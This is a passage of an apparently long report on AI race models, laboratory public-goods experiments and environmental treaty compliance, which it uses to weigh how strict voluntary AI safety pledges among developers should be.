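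If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety slightly is more likely to win but raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, these effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. When µ and e are both 1, that chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity, e, lowers these chances to zero and 60%.

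Knowing more about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give a risk of zero if no team knows any team's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. A team that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead.

In Armstrong and colleagues' full-information case, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the runner-up. If the runner-up credibly promised to take some precautions, the leader could take more of its own and still win. The model doesn't include pledges, but this result suggests that the runner-up's pledge would be the most useful. Even a partial one may improve safety more than a full pledge from the developer in fifth place.

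*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms put more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect to be worse off for it. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

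In the same model, if one firm commits to being slower and safer, its rivals should slow down too. This is the opposite of what Anthropic expects if one developer pauses alone. If rivals did slow down, small, strict pledges would be better than they look in the five-developer example, because they would also lower the risk from outsiders. But the commitment has to be credible, and the rivals have to be racing only because of pressure from others.

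### Voluntary commitments with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, model a voluntary safety pledge. Two developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. Safe development has a cost and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe development is free and faster, for example at speed 1.5. A developer that wins through unsafe development may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained.

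At a speed of 1.5, two unsafe developers do better than two safe ones if the chance of disaster is below a third. Between a third and 78%, developers face a dilemma because both would be better off safe, but the unsafe strategy spreads as developers copy whoever does well. Above 78%, safe development is still better for the pair, and the same copying makes it spread by itself.

Before each race, the developers can agree to develop safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it. A developer that accepts and then develops unsafely can be punished with a loss of speed, either by its partner or by an outside institution. A developer that refuses to commit faces no punishment, but most of those willing to commit develop unsafely when their partner refuses, so a developer can't count on an easy win over a careful rival by refusing.

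Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers who copied successful strategies. At low risk, most openly refused to commit. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most common strategy was to commit, keep the promise and punish partners who broke it. At high risk, most developed safely without committing. In a version of the model without commitments, where all unsafe development could be punished, developers took risks less often, even where taking risks made them better off.

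The result depends on punishment slowing the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. In the favourable case, the cheat loses 1 unit of speed and the punisher only 0.3. When the punisher also lost 1 unit, some developers signed and then cheated. This is a reason not to overlook breaches to keep members. If a developer openly refuses to sign, the other at least knows what to expect, whereas a false promise leads the other to take precautions alone.

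However, the model has a large gap because the reckless developer loses its winnings in a disaster but nobody else is harmed. When Han and colleagues call risk-taking socially beneficial at low risk, they therefore aren't counting harm to the public. The model also allows only fully safe or fully unsafe behaviour, so it can't be used to work out how to treat a signatory that keeps half of its promises. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges this simplification in the group's work.

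### When rivals restrain themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for AI companies to "pace the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) then asked, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when two profit-seeking firms would do so without government intervention. In their model, each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 to a top speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, less than 1. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge. The other firm's capability does not affect the risk.

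In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The firms' behaviour depends on the danger of racing, summarised in one number, the "effective hazard".

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), they cannot settle into pacing, meaning that both keep level with safety knowledge.
- From there up to (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable.
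- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and racing no longer is.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1. An agreement helps most between them, where both firms would prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one example in that range, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then resumes racing, ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. The leader would do better by slowing down if the rival would start pacing once it caught up.

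In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, a firm that is behind races at full speed, while the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up if it isn't too far ahead of that knowledge. This is an argument for strict limits on members at the frontier and light limits on those behind it. The light limits would have to end once a follower caught up, and a leader that values its lead highly may prefer to keep racing.

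Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, it can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. In most of the middle range, pacing then lasts only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten this delay. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information adds to the danger, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot respond to one another. Knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners, but if the team can see whether the rival is keeping to an agreed pace, it has a reason to keep to that pace too.

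Trust also affects whether firms stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops developing can't start again, and it may suspect that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until there is a disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to the end. Faster detection doesn't always help here, because it can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped. An organiser who overlooks a breach might therefore do more damage than the breach itself, if other members take it as a sign that the offender will never hold back.

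Models of agreements between states produce similar results. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each choose whether to pause or race to superintelligence, with racing assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both regard losing control as bad enough, each pauses out of self-interest. If they fear it less and are nearly level, both race. Between these extremes, both may prefer a joint pause but need to trust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. A smaller prize for winning makes pausing easier to sustain. The model does not cover a modest slowdown, because states can only race or pause.

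*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement is most stable when being the first to defect raises a party's chance of winning the least. A party also loses more by abandoning an agreement that removes more of the danger. By this reasoning, a stricter agreement can be easier to keep, but only if it removes a lot of danger without giving a defector much of a head start. In the treaty models, by contrast, higher standards usually drive members away.

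### AI and climate as cooperation problems

AI has far fewer important actors than climate policy. In the basic treaty model, a stable coalition has at most three members, which is a tiny share of 190 countries but could be most of the frontier developers. With so few developers, each departure matters more, and so does the identity of the developer that leaves. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) look for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health, and warn that broad cooperation must not dilute the responsibility of the developers and states with the most power over AI.

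A company also gives up more by showing restraint if it could lose its lead as a result. A country that cuts emissions pays for it but usually keeps its position relative to other countries, whereas a developer that delays a model may lose customers, staff and investment to a rival, and perhaps its ability to influence what happens next. However, if a disaster would also destroy the leader's business, the leader has a strong private reason to be careful. Countries have no equivalent reason to cut emissions, because no single country's emissions would do that much damage to the country itself.

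Compliance is also harder to observe for AI than for emissions, which governments can estimate from the fuel a country burns. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that having few labs makes violations easier to notice but doesn't remove the cost of verifying each deal. Large training runs are easiest to check because they need thousands of expensive, specialised chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a US–China halt that relies on tracking those chips, with inspectors on site. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is much harder to monitor. Even the hardware checks may be hard to agree on. Chatham House, a think tank, argues that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes.

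The group of leading AI developers can change quickly. Scher and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint US–Chinese pause that did not bind other countries might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A strict pledge with few signatories may therefore cover most of the risk when companies sign it but much less a year or two later, so its organiser needs a way to bring in newcomers.

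A fixed rule can also become more lenient over time. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, but they expect better algorithms and data to make models trained within that limit more capable. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about as much harm next year as this year, but the same amount of computing will produce a more capable model, so an AI pledge based on computing power has to keep tightening to stay as strict as it was at signing.

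## Laboratory experiments on joining, pledging and punishing

Most of the models so far assume that each party cares only about its own payoff. Economists have tested this assumption, and several of the models' predictions, by having people play games with the same structure for money. The players are usually students who sit at separate computers and don't know who their partners are. They cooperate more than the models predict, but they give less when others do. Easier terms did not attract more members in the most direct test of whether they would.

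### The public goods game

In a public goods game, each player divides a sum of money between a private account and a common pot, which pays every player the same amount whether or not they contributed. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding in Public Good Experiments* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), each player in a group of four started with 20 tokens, and each token in the pot paid every player 0.4 tokens. A contributed token was therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the player who gave it.

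| Players who give all 20 tokens | Payoff of each giver | Payoff of each player who gives nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| One | 8 | 28 |
| Two | 16 | 36 |
| Three | 24 | 44 |
| Four | 32 | – |

This is the same dilemma as in the five-developer example. Giving everything leaves a player with 12 fewer tokens than giving nothing, whatever the others do, so selfish players would all give nothing and get 20 each, instead of the 32 each they would get if they all gave everything.

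Real players do better than that at first. The 140 students in this experiment played ten rounds, with new partners each time. They gave about 8 tokens on average in the first round, and contributions then fell by roughly 0.6 tokens per round. Economists have seen the same decline in many other experiments.

Fischbacher and Gächter asked players how much they would give if the other three in their group gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. Players had a reason to answer honestly because their answers could affect their earnings. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Another 23% would give nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Another 12% matched the others up to a point and then gave less, and the other 10% fitted no pattern.

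On average, people would give about 1 token if the others gave nothing, and 0.425 tokens more for each token the others gave on average. If the others gave all 20, the average player would give only 9.5. This partial matching is enough to explain the decline. Contributions would stay at 8 tokens if everybody matched the others exactly, but they keep falling when everybody gives a bit less than they expect from others, even in a group with no free riders.

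The same rule gives a rough estimate of how much an overlooked breach might reduce contributions. Suppose one of the four players cuts their contribution from 20 tokens to 5. Each of the other three sees the average contribution of their fellow players fall by 5 tokens, and gives about 2.1 tokens less. The pot loses 15 tokens directly and another 6.4 through the others' response. The offender loses only about 2.6 tokens from that response, after saving 9 from the original cut, so the response reduces contributions further without deterring the breach.

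People react gradually, however. In the repeated rounds, their expectations for the next round were a weighted average of what they had expected before and what they had just seen, with slightly more weight on what they had expected. One bad round therefore did less harm than several in a row.

### Deciding whether to join

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, added a step before players contributed. Players in groups of four first said whether they were willing to join an organisation whose members must give all 20 of their tokens. Those who were willing learned how many others were, then voted on whether to form the organisation, which required unanimity and cost its members 2 tokens in total. Anyone who stayed out could give as little as they liked. Of the 164 participants, 88 played this game for 20 rounds with the same partners, and the rest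 played the ordinary game for comparison.

With a return of 0.4 per token, three players gain by forming an organisation without the fourth. Each member gets 23.3 tokens after costs, compared with 20 if nobody gives anything, while the outsider gets 44. Selfish players would accept this, just as three parties form the stable coalition in the basic treaty model, but the students mostly refused to form an organisation of three. When three players were willing to join, the organisation went ahead in 23% of cases. When all four were willing, it went ahead in 69% of cases overall and 94% in the last five rounds. Of the organisations that formed, 83% included all four players.

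Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to fairness, since people dislike paying for somebody who earns almost twice as much by doing nothing. Some players may also have been waiting for the fourth player to join in a later round. Because the vote had to be unanimous, the 23% success rate makes reluctance look more widespread than it was. If the three willing players voted independently, about 61% of their votes were yes.

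The option to form an organisation raised average contributions from 5.0 to 10.6 tokens. In a second version, with a return of 0.65 per token, contributions averaged 14.1 tokens with the option and 12.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When players in that version failed to agree, they gave 8.5 tokens, less than players who never had the option, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

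These results make minimum participation clauses look more promising than the treaty models did. Those models cast doubt on whether parties would carry out a threat to abandon an agreement when one party refuses to join, but many of the students did so at their own expense. The same behaviour counts against a small, strict pledge, since companies that would gain by going ahead without a rival may refuse to do so on principle.

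#### Do easier terms attract members?

Kosfeld and colleagues fixed the terms at full contribution, but Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010) varied them in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* to test the claim that less demanding terms can achieve more. They put 500 students into groups of ten, with 100 students in each of five versions of the game, for ten paid rounds. Costs and benefits had the same form as in the ten-party treaty example. A selfish player acting alone would give 5 tokens, while the group as a whole would do best if everyone gave 50.

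In the strict version, coalition members had to give the amount that was best for the members as a group. In the lenient version, they had to give half of that. In a third version, players decided whether to join. Those who joined then learned the coalition's size and each proposed a minimum contribution, and the lowest proposal bound them all. The other two versions had no coalitions. In one, everybody gave what they liked, and in the other, all ten players had to take part in setting a minimum.

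| Version | Average number of members | Average contribution, all ten players | Average contribution, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| Strict coalition | 3.5 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
| Lenient coalition | 3.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| Members set a minimum | 5.1 | 14.8 | 13.4 |
| All ten set a minimum | 10 (compulsory) | 22.1 | 27.5 |

The theory predicted that coalitions would have three members on strict terms and six on lenient ones. Strict coalitions were close to the predicted size, but lenient ones were no larger. Halving the obligation therefore lowered contributions, which fell below what people gave with no agreement at all.

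Most people stayed out on lenient terms even though joining was profitable. By the game's payoff formula, an outsider facing three members on lenient terms would have earned 50 points (€0.50) more by joining than by staying out. On strict terms, a fourth member would have lost 75 points. To see the gain, players had to work out that the existing members would give more when the coalition grew, which many students may not have done. AI companies can hire people to work this out, but their rivals' promises may not grow in this way, since most pledges have a fixed text.

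Letting members set the terms attracted more of them. Dannenberg and colleagues suggest that joining felt safer because members didn't have to commit to a particular amount until they had seen how many others had joined. The lowest proposal then applied to everyone, so no member had to give more than they had offered. But this version differs from the lenient coalition in both who sets the terms and when, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

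The extra breadth came with some loss of depth. The minimum, relative to the amount that was best for the members, fell by about 7 percentage points for each additional member. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a demanding minimum. The minimum mattered a great deal, because 65% of contributions in this version were exactly at the minimum or at the same amount chosen freely.

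In the last two rows of the table, standards rose by themselves only when nobody could stay out, which bears on the hope that an easy pledge will tighten over time. When all ten players had to take part, they proposed higher minimums, and average contributions rose from 16.8 tokens in the first five rounds to 27.5 in the last five. When players could stay out, average contributions fell from 16.3 to 13.4. The published version of the study, *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2014), therefore draws a pessimistic conclusion about voluntary coalitions.

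*Coalition Formation and Voting In Public Goods Games* (2012) compares coalitions that set their contributions by unanimity, qualified majority or simple majority. The voting rule changed the depth and breadth of the coalitions but made no significant difference to total welfare.

### Pledges and what follows them

In the experiments on joining, the computer made members keep their commitments, a guarantee that many AI pledges lack. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a looser arrangement. In it, 195 students played in groups of five, and each group faced a possible catastrophe.

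Each player had 5 cheap chips, worth €0.10 each, and 15 expensive ones, worth €1 each. Each chip in the pot paid €0.05 to every player. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, everybody lost €20. Each chip above 50 cut the chance of that loss by 2 percentage points, reaching zero at 100. A player who gave an expensive chip above the threshold therefore gave up €1 for an expected return of about €0.45, while the expected return to the whole group was about €2.25.

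The group first chose a target, then each player announced a pledge, and then they contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four versions, players also graded one another on the German school scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end. Everyone saw the average grades, which had no effect on earnings.

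Players promised more when they knew that a review would follow the pledges or come at the end. They proposed group targets about 13 chips higher, and higher targets led to higher pledges. Contributions changed much less. Only the final review came close to having a clear effect on them. Contributions were 19% higher with it than without review, which lowered the probability of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. Even that difference may be due to chance, since each version of the experiment had only nine or ten groups.

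The timing of the review affected what players rewarded. Before anyone had contributed, players gave good grades for high pledges. After the first stage of contributions, pledges no longer affected the grades. At the end, players marked down those who had pledged a lot and given little. This is a small argument for reviewing AI companies on what they have done, since a review of their published plans alone may reward generous wording.

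Early shortfalls also mattered in the experiment. Barrett and Dannenberg classed players who gave 5 chips or fewer in the first stage as free riders. Only one of the 11 groups that ended with at least 75 chips had a free rider, while the six groups that ended with 50 or fewer averaged 1.7 free riders. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because a player who gives little lowers the group's total. But conditional cooperators widened it by cutting their own contributions in the second stage.

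Pledge and review did better in another experiment, which tested a simplified form of Harstad's model. The model predicts higher contributions only if players are uncertain about future payoffs, but pledge and review made groups more efficient in every version, and the gain lasted longest where there was no uncertainty. This is probably because conditional cooperators can make a generous offer and see how their partners respond before it costs them anything, which a company publishing a unilateral pledge cannot do.

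#### One common promise or many separate ones

The form of a promise may matter more than whether anyone enforces it. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, had 500 participants play in groups of four. In their main experiments, the players differed in how much they had and how much they gained from the pot. Everyone could choose whether to negotiate, and the groups negotiated in one of three ways:

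- Individual commitments, where each player promised an amount of their own choosing.
- A tailored agreement, where all the negotiators had to agree on a separate amount for each of them.
- A uniform commitment, where each negotiator proposed one minimum for all of them and the lowest proposal applied.

The computer enforced the promises in some sessions, while in others players could break them without penalty. The amounts below are percentages of the amount that would have been best for the group, averaged over all players, including those who did not negotiate.

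| | Promised, with enforcement | Given, with enforcement | Promised, without enforcement | Given, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 40 | 45 | 65 | 34 |
| Tailored | 33 | 48 | 25 | 34 |
| Uniform | 73 | 83 | 78 | 52 |

Between 82% and 89% of players joined the negotiations in every case, so the more demanding uniform commitment did not deter people from taking part. It worked because the player with the lowest proposal could raise everyone's contribution by proposing more, and nobody risked having to give more than they had offered. Even without enforcement, the uniform commitment produced higher contributions than enforced individual promises.

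Individual promises rose from 40% to 65% when enforcement was removed, but contributions fell from 45% to 34%. This is a reason to be cautious about taking an AI pledge's strict wording as a sign of strict conduct when nobody checks compliance.

The tailored agreements mostly failed because the players couldn't agree. Only 43% of negotiations succeeded, although the successful ones came close to the best outcome. When Schmidt and Ockenfels made all the players identical, tailored agreements did about as well as uniform ones (58% and 57%). Gilligan's treaty model favours separate terms, but it has one state propose them all. The students had to bargain for three minutes over who should give what, so separate terms may be harder to reach even if they are better in theory.

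If one negotiator proposes zero under a uniform minimum, the minimum for everyone is zero. Schmidt and Ockenfels therefore don't recommend negotiating one among all 190 or so countries at once. They suggest starting with a club of major players who are willing to accept a serious minimum, then using rewards and penalties to bring in others. Applied to AI, this is closer to starting with strict commitments from a small group than to signing up everyone on the easiest terms.

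It would also be hard to find a suitable minimum for AI developers. For climate change, Schmidt and Ockenfels propose a carbon price, a single number that applies to everyone and is fairly easy to check. AI safety has no agreed measure of this kind. Developers could all promise to spend the same number of days on testing, for example, but that number would be a poor measure of how good the tests were.

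### Expulsion and punishment

An organiser who won't overlook a breach can threaten to remove the offender. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2005), players could vote to expel members of their group. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what players had, and the groups earned significantly more than groups without the vote. In a 2004 working version, Cinyabuguma and colleagues reported that players expelled only the lowest contributors. Contributions dropped sharply in the last round, when expulsion was no longer a threat.

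Later experiments varied how exclusion works, for instance by removing the lowest contributor automatically, and the threat of exclusion still generally raised cooperation. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment* tested a weaker threat, a single vote on expulsion after round 5 of 15. In one version, the players also voted after round 10 on whether to punish those who remained, and the prospect of this second vote raised contributions in the rounds before it.

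People may even come to prefer a group that punishes. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 participants, in seven groups of 12, choose repeatedly between a community without sanctions and one where members could reward those who cooperated and punish those who didn't. Most participants avoided the community with sanctions at first, but by the end everyone had moved there, and cooperation in it was strong.

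Seven European laboratories later repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants. In five of them, the results met every replication criterion the researchers had set in advance. The results in the other two were weaker but in the same direction. The finding is now one of the better-established in the area. It counts against the idea that strict enforcement must drive members away, because people who were wary of sanctions joined once they could see that the members were doing well.

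However, people who left or were expelled in these experiments also lost the benefit of the group's contributions, whereas an expelled AI developer still benefits from the others' safety precautions. In Dannenberg and colleagues' experiment, where outsiders shared the benefits in full, strict coalitions attracted only three or four of the ten players.

Expulsion can still hurt an AI company if it also loses a government contract or its reputation, but tying a public good to a private benefit does not reliably help. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) linked cooperation on a public good to cooperation on trade in a laboratory experiment. Whether the link helped or did harm depended on how much the players stood to gain from each.

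### From students to AI companies

Laboratory experiments are best at comparing rules. The experimenter changes one rule and keeps the rest of the game the same, so a difference in contributions must come from the rule or from chance. Real pledges rarely allow such a clean comparison. The absolute numbers from experiments apply much less well outside the laboratory. Groups of students in Munich delivered 52% of the best possible effort, but that is no reason to expect the same percentage from AI companies.

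Most of these experiments used groups of four or five, which is close to the number of leading developers, so group size is not a serious problem. Dannenberg and colleagues used groups of ten, which is further from that number, and got the most discouraging results on joining.

The students typically earned between €10 and €25 for an hour or two and answered to nobody, whereas a chief executive answers to a board and investors and may care less about whether an agreement is fair. But a company has another reason to do less when its rivals do less, because a rival that skips a safety test can take its customers. AI companies may therefore respond to a shortfall more strongly than the students did, although none of these experiments tested that.

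People can respond only to what they see. The students always learned exactly how much the group had given, and in some games how much each player had given. AI companies can see whether a rival has appointed an auditor, but not how thorough the auditor's tests were. So a missed public deadline is the kind of breach most likely to make other companies cut back, and openly overlooking it is riskier than missing a fault that nobody knows about. Hidden breaches do harm in a different way, because companies that suspect rivals of cheating and can't check may expect less of them without any evidence, and the experiments suggest that people contribute less when they expect less from others.

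None of the games has a winner, and a student who gives generously earns less that day but starts the next round on equal terms. The closest thing to a race in these experiments is the last round, when players have no later rounds to consider. Cinyabuguma and colleagues' groups cooperated almost fully until the last round, when cooperation fell sharply. A company that believes the next model will determine who leads the industry may behave like players in that round.

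## The record of environmental treaties

The stakes are far higher in treaties than they were in these experiments. International lawyers often say that countries keep nearly all of their treaties nearly all of the time, even though other members rarely punish a breach. This could be a reason for an organiser of AI pledges to be patient with companies that fall short, but that depends on why countries comply, which scholars have debated since the early 1990s.

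### Two explanations for high compliance

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break a treaty on purpose. They offer this only as the more useful working assumption, since nobody has found a sensible way to measure how often governments comply. A government helps to write the treaties it joins and can refuse to sign, so the terms usually suit it. Officials then follow the treaty by routine instead of reassessing each year whether it still serves the government's interests, and anyone who proposes an open breach will struggle to persuade colleagues.

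Chayes and Chayes think most breaches have more ordinary causes. The wording may be unclear, a country may lack the staff or money to do what it promised, or the change may take longer than the treaty allows. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much of these chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that didn't know how to collect the data, a problem punishment would not have fixed. The members set up a group of experts to help these countries, and reporting improved.

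Chayes and Chayes therefore recommend holding members to an "acceptable" level of compliance. They compare this to American interstate highways, where the average driver goes perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit and the police stop only drivers who go much faster.

Their best example of patience comes from arms control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although its 1972 treaty with the US on missile defences allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of the country. The US complained for years and tied the issue to future agreements, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Throughout the dispute, neither side built the missile defences that the treaty was meant to prevent.

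But this example also shows a risk of patience. The Soviet Union had earlier built radars up to 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably too far. The US didn't react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet government to put the next one even further inland.

Chayes and Chayes think there are limits to what members should tolerate, because they suspect that a treaty can collapse once enough members defect, or once a major one does. In 1989, members of the treaty on trade in endangered species voted to ban the ivory trade. Any member could legally opt out, but an opt-out by Japan, a major trader, might have wrecked the ban. The US hinted at trade sanctions, other members threatened to move the next conference away from Kyoto, and Japan accepted the ban. Members were stricter about this legal opt-out than they usually were about actual breaches, because it threatened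 the purpose of the treaty.

#### The case against patience

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that countries comply because most treaties require little of them. They imagine a school board member who attends concerts to find out whether cuts to music funding have done any harm. Orchestras in her district now rehearse 75% less, but they make as few mistakes as those in a district that made no cuts, because they choose easier pieces. She overlooks this and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. Governments likewise avoid treaties that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show that they would comply with stricter ones.

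Downs and colleagues, like Harstad, argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishment. In one of their examples, two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each country would respond to cheating by suspending the deal for two periods. Even the threat to end the deal permanently can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

The history of trade agreements fits this argument. Under the earlier world trade rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. European countries strengthened their common court as they integrated further. By contrast, the Mediterranean countries dropped any meaningful limits on dumping to reach consensus on a plan to protect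 their sea, and pollution then increased.

Some breaches are also hard to blame on unclear rules or a lack of means. Downs and colleagues cite the naval treaty the great powers negotiated in Washington in the early 1920s, which they consider the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made. Japan broke it systematically and often secretly, for example by building a cruiser 20% larger than announced.

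In a footnote, Chayes and Chayes give an example that supports their critics. Members of the whaling convention fully complied with their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

#### The same case read both ways

Both pairs of explanations apply to the rules on oil pollution from tankers. From 1954, an international agreement limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea. Discharges in mid-ocean were hard to check, and they ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978, governments began requiring separate tanks for ballast water, so that it never mixed with oil. The tanks were expensive, but almost every shipowner complied.

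Chayes and Chayes attribute this to how easily inspectors can see whether a ship has the tanks. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and that each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000. Easy inspection and the threat of penalties were probably both necessary, since a port can't detain a ship for a fault it can't see, and finding faults achieves little without a penalty.

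For AI pledges, this suggests replacing promises about hidden conduct with requirements that outsiders can check, such as the White House accord's duty to hire an auditor. But hiring an auditor doesn't directly prevent unsafe conduct in the way that a separate tank physically keeps oil out of ballast water.

An organiser can also use the causes that Chayes and Chayes identify to judge a late or incomplete effort. Unclear wording is a plausible excuse for an AI company that has promised to keep risks "tolerable". A lack of capacity is also a plausible excuse if nobody yet knows how to run the test the company promised. Neither excuses a large company that hasn't hired an auditor by an agreed date.

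The dispute doesn't settle whether a small, strict group achieves more than a large, lenient one. Downs and colleagues suggest that keeping out countries that would often defect may let the others set and enforce a higher standard, but they say they don't know how often governments face this choice. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have increased cooperation more than all efforts to settle disputes and enforce rules.

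### Which treaties attract members

If strict terms drive countries away, stricter treaties should have fewer members. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, using 211 global environmental treaties and protocols that any country could join. They counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006, and the counts ranged from 1 to 180.

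They argue that a treaty's depth has several parts, which may affect membership differently. They recorded whether each text contained numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement, dispute settlement, help for members and a secretariat. Then they estimated how much each feature changed the number of ratifications, allowing for each treaty's subject, how long it had been open, and whether it dealt with a shared international resource or a domestic one.

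| Feature of the treaty | Change in ratifications |
|---|---|
| Numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6%, may be chance |
| Enforcement | +6%, may be chance |
| A way to settle disputes | +29% |
| Technical or financial help for all members | +79% |
| Technical or financial help for developing countries | +648% |
| Its own secretariat | −34% |

Environmental treaties with numerical targets had fewer members, but those with monitoring and enforcement did not. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more countries. They had also expected secretariats to attract members by helping them comply. They did not find this, and suggest that treaties with their own secretariats may be more ambitious. Treaties about shared resources had about 45% fewer ratifications than those about domestic ones, as the theory of free riding predicts.

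The figure for numerical targets is less certain than it looks. In an earlier draft by Bernauer and colleagues, which controlled for a slightly different set of treaty features, targets reduced ratifications by only 13%, an effect that could have been due to chance. Numerical targets also aren't necessarily demanding. The study would classify a treaty as having specific obligations even if it let every country double its pollution.

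The result for enforcement has a similar problem. Bernauer and colleagues recorded whether a treaty had an enforcement clause but could not tell whether anyone used it, and they accept that most such clauses may exist in name only. Countries have no reason to stay out of a treaty because of a penalty they never expect to face. An AI company might therefore readily accept a clause on outside inspection but withdraw from the commitment once inspections begin.

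The largest effect is for help to developing countries, which is associated with about seven and a half times as many ratifications. Only about 25 of the treaties offered such help, and cause and effect may run the other way. Negotiators are most likely to offer money when they need poorer countries to join, so these treaties may have attracted many members partly because they were designed for everyone. This estimate is too large to take literally, but it is reasonable to think that help attracts countries that would otherwise struggle to comply.

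Ratification is also weak evidence of what a treaty achieves. The study weights a tiny island state and the US equally, and it doesn't measure pollution. It counts 109 ratifications for Kyoto, well above the 64 predicted from the treaty's design, but most of those countries had no emissions target.

### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

Three agreements on the atmosphere show more directly what members did after joining.

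| | Montreal Protocol (1987) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Every UN member state | Most countries, but not the US, and only 37 with targets | Nearly every country, but the US left again in 2026 |
| Demands | Halve the use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, later end it | Binding targets, on average 3.3% below 1990 emissions | Targets that each country sets for itself |
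| Response to shortfalls | Mostly help, with trade restrictions in reserve | A tougher target in the next period | Public review without penalties |
| Outcome | Almost complete phase-out | No measurable effect on emissions | No measurable effect by 2022 |

#### Montreal

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of an agreement that started easy and became strict. In 1985, governments signed a convention that required them only to cooperate on research and share information, as far as their means allowed. Two years later, as the evidence against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans) grew stronger, they agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use by 2000. In 1990, five years after the convention, they changed the target to a complete phase-out by the same date.

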